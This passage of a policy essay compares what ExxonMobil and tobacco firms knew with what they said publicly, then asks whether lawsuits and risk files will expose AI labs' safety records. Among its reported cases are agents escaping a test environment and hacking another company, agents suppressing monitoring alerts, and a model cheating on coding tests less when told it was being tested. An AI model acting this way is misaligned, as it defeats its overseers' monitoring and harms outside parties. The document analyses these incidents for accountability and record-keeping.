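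The company's spokesman, Todd Spitler, responded that its understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community" (Michigan Public, 2023). Supran and his co-authors would agree that this is true of the company's scientists. They disagree with the company over whether its public statements kept up with what those scientists understood, and Spitler's response doesn't settle that.

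### The company's objections

In 2020 Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president of research and development, published a comment on the 2017 study in the same journal. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, one of his two main objections was about sampling. He wrote that the researchers had examined only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, and that Greenpeace, which campaigns against the company, had "cherry-picked" them.

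Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so the relevant sample was bound to be small. This doesn't rule out bias, because Greenpeace could have picked the worst of a small group. Supran and Oreskes did more to meet the objection in an addendum, where they repeated the work with a wider search. They searched a newspaper database for climate-related words and found 1,448 advertisements. Eight assistants helped to remove the irrelevant ones, and Supran and Oreskes coded the remaining 267.

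For 1989 to 2004, the period of the first study, the new sample included 39 advertorials that took a position, up from 26 in the first sample. Of these 39, 28 (72%) expressed only doubt and 8 (21%) acknowledged human-caused warming. The researchers said this reinforced their finding. The pattern did hold, but the first sample had overstated it somewhat, with 81% expressing only doubt. Across all years, the share expressing only doubt was 51%. After 2004, the company's advertorials increasingly acknowledged the problem, though nearly always implicitly, by discussing ways to cut emissions.

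Swarup's other objection, about attribution, is harder to answer. The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign*, an opinion piece that takes the company's side, says that Mobil alone issued 70% of the public documents the study used as examples of doubt, while over 95% of the internal documents were Exxon's. If so, much of the study compared what Exxon's scientists thought with what Mobil told newspaper readers.

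Parts of the 2017 paper treat Exxon and Mobil as one company before they merged. Supran and Oreskes contrasted a 1996 advertorial, which argued that particles from burning fuel offset greenhouse warming, with a 1985 report whose authors had not found that argument very convincing. But those authors worked with Exxon, and the advertorials before the merger were Mobil's. Supran and Oreskes also described how Exxon planned in 1988 and 1989 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science, and added that "they" ran a first climate advertorial in 1989, which was also Mobil's.

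The researchers replied that ExxonMobil had inherited responsibility for both companies. That may be true in law, but the companies merged in 1999, so the merger can't show that Mobil's staff knew in 1996 what was in Exxon's files. The researchers also offered evidence about Mobil itself. In a 1983 status report, Mobil staff noted that a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the planet by about 1.7 to 3.3°C and that governments might restrict fossil fuels, though they cautioned that the warming estimate might be wrong. A 1995 primer on climate science is better evidence. Mobil helped write it for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, and the writers found that contrarians offered no "convincing arguments against the conventional model". Two years later, Mobil ran the advertorial claiming that little was known about the human role in climate change.

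The attribution problem largely disappears after the merger. In 2000 ExxonMobil, which by then had both companies' files, ran an advertorial calling climate models unreliable. The charge therefore still stands against Mobil from 1995 and against the merged company. Supran and Oreskes argue in their addendum that Exxon also spread doubt before the merger. A few well-matched documents support these narrower charges better than the percentages do, because the percentages combine the two companies.

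ExxonMobil also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, her main complaint was that the researchers did the coding themselves, when coders should not know what result is expected. Oreskes had already tweeted in 2015 that Exxon had of course misled the public. The researchers replied that ExxonMobil had commissioned the review for use in lawsuits and that no journal had peer-reviewed it. These are reasons for caution, but they don't answer the complaint. High agreement between two coders who expect the same result is weak evidence that the coding rules are neutral. The researchers had received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund for the 2017 study and later gave expert input in some climate lawsuits,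 so both sides had an interest in the result.

Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind each label, so independent coders could recode all 187 documents and settle the matter with fairly little work. Supran and Oreskes say in their reply that Swarup did not challenge any of their findings about individual documents.

Neuendorf was also right that coding documents cannot show how the public reacted to them. The 2017 study supports the claim "misled the public" in the sense that statements were misleading, but not in the sense that people came away with a false belief.

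### The tobacco findings

Judge Gladys Kessler made the same kind of comparison for tobacco in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the federal racketeering case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Unlike academics, a court can compel companies to produce documents, and it can question their executives under oath and hear their side before it decides.

Kessler found that for 50 years the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" about the health effects of smoking and second-hand smoke, California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports. They had publicly denied or disputed the link between smoking and disease that they privately accepted. She also found that they publicly denied controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted, although the evidence showed they did, according to a compilation of the findings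 that Clear The Air, a Hong Kong campaign group, reposted.

The nicotine finding is stronger than anything in the ExxonMobil studies. Climate forecasts are uncertain, so an oil company can argue that its public doubts were sincere, but a cigarette company knows whether it adjusts the nicotine in its own product. The public denial also concerned that exact practice.

Kessler judged the defendants separately, finding Philip Morris, Reynolds American, Lorillard and British American Tobacco liable but not Liggett, a smaller company. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the relevant part of her decision, according to the legal database vLex. Attributing conduct to individual companies matters because a study that pooled the tobacco companies, as Supran and Oreskes pooled Exxon and Mobil, would have accused Liggett too.

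### What "the company knew" means

A company doesn't have beliefs the way a person does, so "the company knew" needs a definition. Here it means that two things had happened by the date in question. First, someone whose job was to judge the matter had correctly concluded, on evidence that outside experts would have accepted at the time, that a claim was true or that a risk had a certain probability. Second, that conclusion, and how confident the person was in it, had reached someone with the power to change the product or the public statement.

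By this definition, Exxon knew by 1982 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by more than a degree. The company's research arm had given that estimate in a briefing that went to many managers. But Exxon did not know in 1982 that warming had already begun, because the same briefing reported no clear evidence of it. Mobil's 1983 report shows that the company knew scientists were seriously worried, which is a weaker claim than that it knew they were right.

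The definition doesn't combine what different employees knew. Suppose one engineer knows a safeguard fails on Tuesdays and another knows attackers strike on Tuesdays, but they never talk. The company should have put these facts together, and may be negligent because it didn't. But nobody there knew an attack would succeed, so a reassuring announcement would not have been a lie.

Executives could avoid meeting this definition of knowing by telling their staff never to send them bad news. They could then truthfully claim that they did not know. The instruction itself would be damning evidence, but researchers could use it only if someone had kept a record of it.

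### The trial ExxonMobil won

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018 after an investigation. According to The D&O Diary's *Court Rules Against NYAG in ExxonMobil Climate Change Disclosure Trial* (2019), the investigation followed a report that the company's internal assessment of climate-related risks to its business differed greatly from its public one. The state lost, although the case seemed ideal for comparing what a company knew with what it said.

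The case was about the "proxy cost" of carbon, a figure that stood in for the cost of future climate regulation. The state alleged that ExxonMobil used lower costs in its planning than it told investors it used. The company answered that it used one set of figures to estimate world energy demand and another to cost its own projects.

New York dropped two of its four claims against Exxon on the last day of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York's Climate-Change Accounting Case*. In those claims, the state had alleged that the company schemed to mislead investors and that investors relied on its figures. The remaining question was whether Exxon's public statements about proxy costs were materially misleading. Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved any misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor, according to Claims Journal's *Exxon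 Prevails Over New York in Climate Accounting Case* (2019).

ExxonMobil plainly knew both sets of figures, so the definition of knowledge does not help here. The comparison could work only if the private and public figures measured the same thing and the difference would have mattered to a reader. The state could not show that the company had misled investors. Two inconsistent numbers in a company's files can look like deceit until someone who worked there explains what each was for. Ostrager heard eighteen witnesses over twelve days, according to a copy of the decision filed by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2020). A historian who reads the same files in thirty years may not be able to ask anyone what the numbers were for.

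Spitler cited this ruling in response to the 2023 study, but the ruling has little bearing on that study. MPR News' *Exxon wins New York climate change case* (2019) reports that Ostrager wrote that the trial was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". He did not decide whether the advertorials misled newspaper readers. Supran and Oreskes had left shareholder reports out of their 2017 study.

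### One employee's warning

In the invented memo from the start of this reference, a lab employee puts the chance of a safeguard failure at one in ten. If the memo never left the author's team, one employee had concluded that the risk was serious, but the company did not know it. If the executives read the memo before the launch, they knew that a member of their own safety staff had made this estimate, but not necessarily that it was right. Nine other specialists might have put the chance at one in a thousand, with better evidence.

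A later reader needs the replies as well as the warning. An executive who asked for a second opinion and got a convincing one looks very different from one who never answered. If the employee's evidence was good and nobody could fault it, the fact that no one else signed the warning is a poor excuse for ignoring it.

The ExxonMobil studies have a milder version of this problem. Haroon Kheshgi, the company's principal climate scientist, co-wrote almost three-quarters of the peer-reviewed publications, so their 83% rate of acknowledgement largely reflects one person's opinion. ExxonMobil's own list of its climate publications is titled "Haroon's CV" in the file's metadata. Kheshgi's position gives his opinion a lot of weight, but researchers need records such as circulation lists and management briefings to find out whether the people who approved the advertorials ever read the papers.

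### Missing documents and hindsight

The 32 internal documents in the 2017 study are not a random sample of Exxon's files. Reporters at InsideClimate News had published 28 of them and ExxonMobil had offered 22 in its defence, so most appear in both collections. Reporters looking for striking memos and a company trying to defend itself both have little reason to publish dull ones.

Of the 20 internal documents that took a position, 16 acknowledged human-caused warming. By a rough calculation, lowering that rate to the advertorials' 12% would require about 120 more internal documents that took a position but did not acknowledge it. A company of Exxon's size could have written that many, but ExxonMobil has the files and would presumably have published a large set of doubting memos if it had found one.

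Missing documents can also make a company look better than it should. Kessler found that the tobacco companies "destroyed documents" and suppressed research. If they destroyed the most damaging ones, the surviving files understate what the companies knew, and her findings may too.

Purdue's planned opioid repository could give researchers a more representative sample if it includes the staff files that no lawsuit had obtained, as the 2021 terms provided. Lawyers ask for documents that bear on their case, so the ones they receive aren't typical of a company's files. With the wider set of staff files, researchers could count how often OxyContin's sales managers discussed addiction and how many of them dismissed warnings that others passed on.

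Hindsight can also bias the comparison, even when the files are complete, because a reader who knows how things turned out will notice the memos that were right and skip those that were wrong. Supran and his co-authors guarded against this in the 2023 study by scoring every forecast they could find, including one from 1977 that predicted too much warming. Researchers can also limit this bias by writing the coding rules before reading the documents, and by judging doubts against what outside experts believed at the time, as the 2017 study did with its 1990 and 1995 cut-offs.

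Warnings that include a probability are especially easy to misjudge, because a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether the probability was right. The one-in-ten estimate in the invented memo will look prophetic if the safeguards fail and alarmist if they hold, whether or not it was accurate. If the same team had given fifty different risks a one-in-ten chance each, about five should have come true. A later reader can check that only with the other forty-nine estimates.

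### What a record needs

A *date* shows whether a warning came before the public statement. Researchers need the date of the event as well as the date of the document. In their first study, Supran and Oreskes placed the scientist James Black's climate briefing to Exxon's management committee in 1978, but the 2023 study places it in 1977. The one-year difference matters little in that case, but an AI lab can write an assessment and launch the model in the same week.

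The *author's* name and job show which company employed the writer and whether it paid them to judge the question. The *recipients* show how widely the conclusion was shared. Exxon's 1982 briefing is valuable partly because the researchers could establish that it had circulated widely among managers, and that a manager presented one of its graphs again at an internal conference in 1984.

Drafts can connect private knowledge to a public statement more directly than any other evidence. Neither ExxonMobil study had drafts of the advertorials. A draft showing a scientist's correction that was left out of the printed version would settle much of the argument about who knew what.

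*Stated confidence* lets a reader tell a forecast from a guess. Three of the twelve sets of climate forecasts in the 2023 study gave no uncertainty range, and two of these were the only sets to fail the study's first test. Without a range, even a small error counted against them.

The last requirement is *completeness*, meaning that researchers need to know how much of the record is missing. Few records are complete, but a reader can allow for gaps if there is a list of everything that once existed, with a reason for each missing item. Without such a list, researchers can't be sure they have found even all of a company's public statements. Supran and Oreskes searched for advertisements from as far back as 1924 but still could not be sure they had found every advertorial, and they invited ExxonMobil to publish the full set.

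## Whether lawsuits will open AI companies' files in the same way

If lawsuits will open AI labs' files as they opened the tobacco companies' files, legislators have no need to write new rules on preserving them. The argument for leaving the job to the courts has five premises:

1. An AI system does harm, or a lab breaks the law in some other way.
2. Someone has the right to sue over it.
3. The case lasts long enough to reach discovery.
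4. The documents that matter still exist.
5. The public gets to read them, because no court keeps them sealed and no settlement buries them.

All five have to hold in the same case. If each had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had (an invented figure), the chance that a case would end with public documents would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. There will be more than one case, and with ten independent cases at those odds, the chance that at least one would open some files is about 84%. But the cases won't be independent, because a single appeals court ruling could end several of them. Different cases would also open different files, and messages released in a copyright case won't help someone who wants to know what a lab thought about biological weapons.

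### California v. OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI is the best test so far, because it concerns the safety of the company's most advanced models and the state had demanded documents before it sued. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

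The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* compares the public and private sides of a company's record, as the ExxonMobil studies do. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave public assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but that it broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", the usual formula for things a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

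According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them.

The figures OpenAI gave investigators and the public may not cover the same kind of event. New York lost its case against ExxonMobil because two sets of figures that looked inconsistent turned out to have different purposes, and something similar could be true here. OpenAI might have told investigators about every escape, however brief, and the public only about those that affected someone outside the company. To find out, the state would need a list of the incidents that dates and describes each one and explains why OpenAI did or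 did not disclose it. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" describing selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, the state sued without any internal assessments. In OpenAI's defence, the state sued 47 days after serving an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and large companies often take longer than that to search, review and hand over internal files.

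OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer statement, in which the company said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. The company also promised to keep sharing information with Bonta's office. This is a fair answer to the general charge of secrecy, but it doesn't address the gap between 27 and 80.

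The suit has therefore made one important new figure public, and that figure came from what OpenAI told investigators, not from its files. Much of the rest of the suit relies on what OpenAI had already published. Boone notes, for example, that Bonta cites the company's early October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

Discovery or a settlement could change this. The state is asking for court orders, the return of money and profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, although the state could argue for a far higher count based on the number of people misled. Press accounts of the remedies don't mention publishing documents, but Bonta could still ask for that in a settlement, as the states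 that sued Juul and McKinsey did.

### From harm to discovery

California could sue because somebody noticed the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it didn't learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion too, there might have been no case. People rarely sue over an escape that harms nobody, but the lab's records of it would be just as useful to someone studying what the lab knew.

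State attorneys general have the easiest route into court because they can sue over deceptive business practices without showing that anyone suffered a loss. California also bars large AI developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Private plaintiffs using the same consumer law as Bonta must show that they lost money or property. That may be a problem for the nonprofits suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), because their main concern is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If the case survives, discovery could reach all five companies' risk files, but a judge could end it first by deciding that the nonprofits have lost nothing.

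Plaintiffs also have to connect the harm to a particular lab, which is much easier for some harms than for others. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, represents a man who spent 63 days in psychiatric programmes and lost his home after a crisis that he blames on ChatGPT. People who sue over their conversations with a chatbot often have records of them. But the families of people killed in a biological attack might not know that the attacker had used a chatbot, let alone which one, and the records that could show this would be on the lab's servers.

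Some cases will end before discovery. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii writes that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case on the grounds that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. A court that accepted this argument could dismiss the case without examining any of OpenAI's documents.

Still, it seems unlikely that all the current cases will fail this early. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and juries have already sided with similar plaintiffs against Meta over harm to young people. Florida filed the first of the state suits in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings", which Florida could hardly prove without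 obtaining those warnings. OpenAI disputes how its products have been portrayed, and said in a response reported in PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support.

States can also demand documents without suing. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 and, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, asked who at the company had raised safety concerns. The answer could show later researchers whether a warning had reached anyone with the power to act. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena No. 26-0007* (2026) also covers any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models in July, not just the attack on Hugging Face. But investigators can keep what they receive confidential, and may never make any of it public if the investigation ends without a case.

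Companies can use discovery too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, in its litigation with Elon Musk, subpoenaed groups and individuals who had supported stricter AI laws in California. The recipients said OpenAI wanted their private communications about the legislation and information on their funders, and called this intimidation. OpenAI said it was preserving evidence for the Musk case. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a small nonprofit that expects to have to hand over its own messages has another reason not to challenge an AI company.

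### Surviving until someone asks

Documents about the July attack are probably safe from destruction. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Park reports in *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* that they warned the company not to destroy evidence. After that letter, OpenAI could not plausibly claim it had no reason to expect a lawsuit.

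No such letter protects the assessment of a model that has never been involved in a known accident. The nonprofits' suit may help a little, because it names biological weapons among the dangers, so lawyers at all five companies might stop deleting files on that subject. If so, the protection would probably end with the case.

Even a careful litigation hold preserves only what a person or system recorded. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. The roughly 80 incidents that OpenAI reported to California are therefore the ones it detected. If agents suppressed an alert and no one noticed, a court may have no incident report to demand.

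Plaintiffs have also complained about deleted records. The news organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have asked a judge to punish it for deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

### What the New York Times case unsealed

That copyright case has given the public its best look so far at AI companies' internal messages. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. On 17 September 2026, a newly unsealed memorandum quoted staff at both companies. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that AI products were already "largely substitutive" and would become more so. Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, had called the alleged copying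 "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* adds that employees had acknowledged for years that AI tools trained on news would probably replace publishers.

Turley's message is better evidence of what a company knew than Hecht's, though Hecht's got more attention. Turley ran the product, so it was his job to judge whether people used it instead of reading the news, and he could have changed the product. Hecht is a scientist, and his opinion has no special authority on whether the copying amounted to theft, which is a legal and moral question.

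The case also shows how testimony can add to documents. According to The News International's *OpenAI and Microsoft quotes on AI threaten news copyright defense* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he would have made OpenAI retrain its models if he had known it was collecting articles from behind paywalls. The publishers' lawyers can now look for any earlier message telling him about the paywalls, which would contradict his testimony.

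The publishers chose these quotations to win their case. They argue that the messages undermine the defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. They had less reason to quote any reply in which a colleague told Turley he was wrong, so a reader of the memorandum can't tell whether such replies exist.

Readers also won't get the full files any time soon. American courts recognise a public right to see documents that the parties use to argue their case, but not everything that one side hands to the other in discovery. Courts can seal even the documents that the parties do use. PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026) describes a legal news publisher's attempt to unseal parts of a proposed new complaint and 15 exhibits. The judge had rejected that complaint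 in August, in a ruling that cited paragraphs the public could not read. OpenAI wanted secrecy partly to protect contract prices and details of its models. The publishers in the case did not object to unsealing, but Microsoft did, and by mid-October the court had not ruled. The parties have until January 2027 to file their main request about which evidence should stay sealed.

The speed of the case is encouraging for anyone who defends litigation as a way to open company files. The public saw the messages less than three years after the *Times* sued, whereas tobacco plaintiffs sued for four decades before many internal papers came out. The messages also came out well before any verdict, since publishers with claims over 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling in November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

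But the publishers had the money to keep litigating and a reason to quote the messages in public. An injured person may reasonably prefer to settle, and has no obligation to keep suing for documents that would mainly benefit strangers. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits over harm to teenagers, without announcing the terms.

### The subjects these cases reach

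Musk's suit against OpenAI got further than almost any other AI case but revealed little about how the company assesses danger. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) described the dispute as one about power, saying its other founders had refused to give Musk control in 2017 and 2018.

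The founders' emails do include one early decision about safety. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, because publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. Musk agreed. OpenAI itself published this exchange in 2024, when the emails helped its legal defence.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo in 2023 saying that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". He had relied heavily on material from another executive, and had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The memo is relevant to safety because directors who can't trust the chief executive can't rely on what he tells them about risks, but it does not assess what any model could do.

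Lawyers ask for the documents they need to prove their claims, so the subject of a suit largely determines which files it opens.

| Suit | Files it could open | Files it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft | Training data, effects on news sites | Nearly all safety assessments |
| Musk against OpenAI | Board papers, founders' correspondence | Tests of particular models |
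| States and users over ChatGPT | Launch decisions, tests for harm to users | Weapons tests, unreleased models |
| California against OpenAI | Incident reports, monitoring, test security | Biological risks, other labs |
| Nonprofits against five companies | Potentially the whole risk file | Everything, if the court dismisses it |

A lawsuit about one user can turn up part of a company's much larger file on other risks. In a suit by a woman who says a ChatGPT user threatened to kill her, the *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI has an internal flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" that it has never disclosed. The complaint infers from the flag that such content must be widespread on ChatGPT, but a sensible company would build a filter even for something very rare if a single case could kill thousands.

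Relying on whichever lawsuits happen to be filed would leave large gaps in the record. Apart from the nonprofits' suit, none of these cases is about whether a lab judged biological risks correctly, and most of them target OpenAI. A researcher in 2040 might find plenty about how OpenAI handled one attack in 2026, but almost nothing about whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind had handled similar problems better.

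### How far AI resembles tobacco and oil

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), by a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies. It recommended that governments use the labs' expertise but also create ways to check their safety claims independently.

The case for the analogy rests on who has the information and what they gain by keeping it private. Cigarette companies could study their products in ways outsiders could not, and Exxon's scientists gave managers climate forecasts that the public did not see. AI labs can likewise test a model for months before anyone outside knows it exists, and they earn money by releasing it. Even without unusually dishonest executives, a company with private evidence, a commercial interest and no outside checks will be tempted to describe the evidence favourably. The lawsuits that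 exposed tobacco and opioid companies came after many customers had died.

Critics of the analogy can point to real differences between tobacco and AI. Tobacco companies denied a harm that was already happening, while many AI risks are forecasts. By the 1950s, researchers could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can make that kind of comparison for a catastrophe that has never occurred. A lab that gave such a catastrophe a 5% chance might be wrong without having deceived anyone. A smoker with cancer could also sue, while a person facing a small chance of a future disaster usually can't.

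AI companies' risk assessments are forecasts, as was the work of Exxon's climate scientists, so in this respect AI resembles oil more than tobacco. That weakens the case for relying on the courts, because reporters, not plaintiffs, found the most important Exxon papers. However, researchers could later check Exxon's forecasts against decades of temperature readings. The chance of an AI catastrophe can't be measured each year like temperature, but risk files also contain smaller predictions that can be checked, such as how long a safeguard will resist attack or how often an agent will escape a test. If a lab expected escapes to be very rare, researchers could use a full record of 80 escapes to see how wrong it was.

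Critics can also say that AI labs, unlike cigarette companies, have been largely open about the danger of their products. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. If the public already knows what the labs believe, their files might contain few surprises.

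However, the public warnings are about AI in general, while the reassurances are about particular models and safeguards. A company can sincerely warn that AI could enable terrible cyberattacks while wrongly assuring people that its own test environment is secure. California alleges that OpenAI warned about AI-powered attacks for nearly a decade while giving misleading assurances about its precautions. In court, such warnings could make it harder to argue that a lab concealed the danger, but easier to argue that it should have seen the accident coming.

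The most serious difference is that a catastrophe might come before any trial. Smoking killed people over decades, so a judgment in 2006 could still help save lives. An engineered disease could do most of its damage before anyone sued. According to the same nonprofits, Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that could never pay for the harm has less reason to fear a lawsuit. Its files might still come out in bankruptcy, as Purdue's are supposed to, but too late to warn the people harmed.

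This argument counts strongly against relying on lawsuits to prevent a disaster. It gives less support to preservation rules, because keeping a memo until 2040 would not prevent a disaster in 2027 either.

Defenders of litigation are right that AI companies will face more lawsuits, and sooner, than tobacco companies did. California sued less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack, and the attorneys general pursuing the company come from both parties. They can demand publication of internal documents from the start because they have the tobacco and opioid settlements as models. At least one of these cases will very likely make internal safety documents public within ten years.

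But those documents would come mostly from failures. If a lab correctly judges a model to be safe, or adds a safeguard that works, there will be no victim to sue, and a lab that exaggerates a danger usually won't be sued either. If a lab gave many harms a one-in-ten chance, court records would therefore tend to include the ones that happened and omit most of the ones that didn't, so nobody could tell from those records whether the lab's estimates were accurate.

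## What an AI risk file must contain to be checked years later

Court records will omit most of the dangers that never came true, so a reader in 2040 who wants to know how well a lab judged its risks will need the lab's own file. The final report consists mostly of conclusions, which a reader can seldom test without the material behind them, so the file must include that material too.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, estimates the likelihood of a catastrophe from a newly designed biological weapon. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator thezvi (2026), lists the inputs as a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to make one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50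 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce. The commentator thinks several of the inputs are far too low. To settle that dispute, a later reader would need to know who supplied each figure, what evidence they had and whether anyone gave a figure outside the range.

### Repeating a test

A model's score depends on which version the testers used, what they asked it, which tools it had, how long it could work and how they scored the answers. A later reader needs all of this to repeat the test or even interpret the score.

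The model version behind a test result can be hard to identify. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside testers who could not readily tell which model they were testing. They had asked for Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's safeguards passed some prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark this happened to every prompt, so a score labelled "Fable 5" would have described Opus 4.8. Labs' own assessments can have a similar problem. When Anthropic reviews a new model before using it internally, most or all of the evidence comes from checkpoints, which are versions saved earlier in training.

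Small changes to the prompt can also change a test's result. Anthropic trained an experimental version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores, and it often cheated on impossible coding tasks. When the prompt described the exercise as a test for cheating, it cheated much less.

A model can also score low because testers didn't try hard enough. Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques such as "best-of-N", where the model makes several attempts and the best one is kept. If a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts, it will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Either figure could appear in a report as the model's success rate.

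Readers need records of every run, including the uneventful ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. In ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Someone who picked one run at random would have had a 92% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 harmful actions, but readers can't calculate its rate without knowing how many of the runs used it. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its August report. A lab's file therefore needs copies of outside testers' records as well as the lab's own results.

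*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, explains that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic published for the two models. Some depend on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Simula found similar practices in system cards from OpenAI and Google.

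With full transcripts, a later reader could rescore the old answers, but asking new questions would require the model itself. Researchers in 2032 might find a better way to draw out a hidden ability and want to know whether a 2026 model had it. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. The difficulty is keeping the copy secure, because a thief could run it without its safeguards. The lab would also have to preserve the software that runs the model and the filters used with it, or the reader would be testing a different system.

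### The parts of the file

| Part | What to keep | What a reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | Every run, with its transcript and settings | Whether the reported score is right, and whether the lab chose its best runs |
| Analysis | Calculations, scoring rules, excluded data and the reasons | How the lab got from scores to a conclusion |
| Drafts | Each version, with dates and the names of editors | When a warning became weaker and who changed it |
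| Probabilities | The number, the exact event, the period and who gave it | Whether the lab's estimates were accurate across many risks |
| Dissents | The objection, its evidence and the replies | Whether anyone answered it, and how well |
| Decision | Signatories, what they had read and the threshold in force | Who accepted the risk, and on what information |
| Corrections | Old and new text, the date and the reason | What the lab believed at each point |

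All of this is worth much less if nobody can show that the lab left it unaltered.

Drafts matter because reports change under review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) relies largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, when Anthropic finished the main draft. The company then edited the report in response to reviewers and published it on 28 October (Anthropic, 2025). A reader with only the final text can't tell which sentences were the writers' first judgement and which they added to satisfy a reviewer. Anthropic also released an internal review and one by METR, so readers can at least see the criticism.

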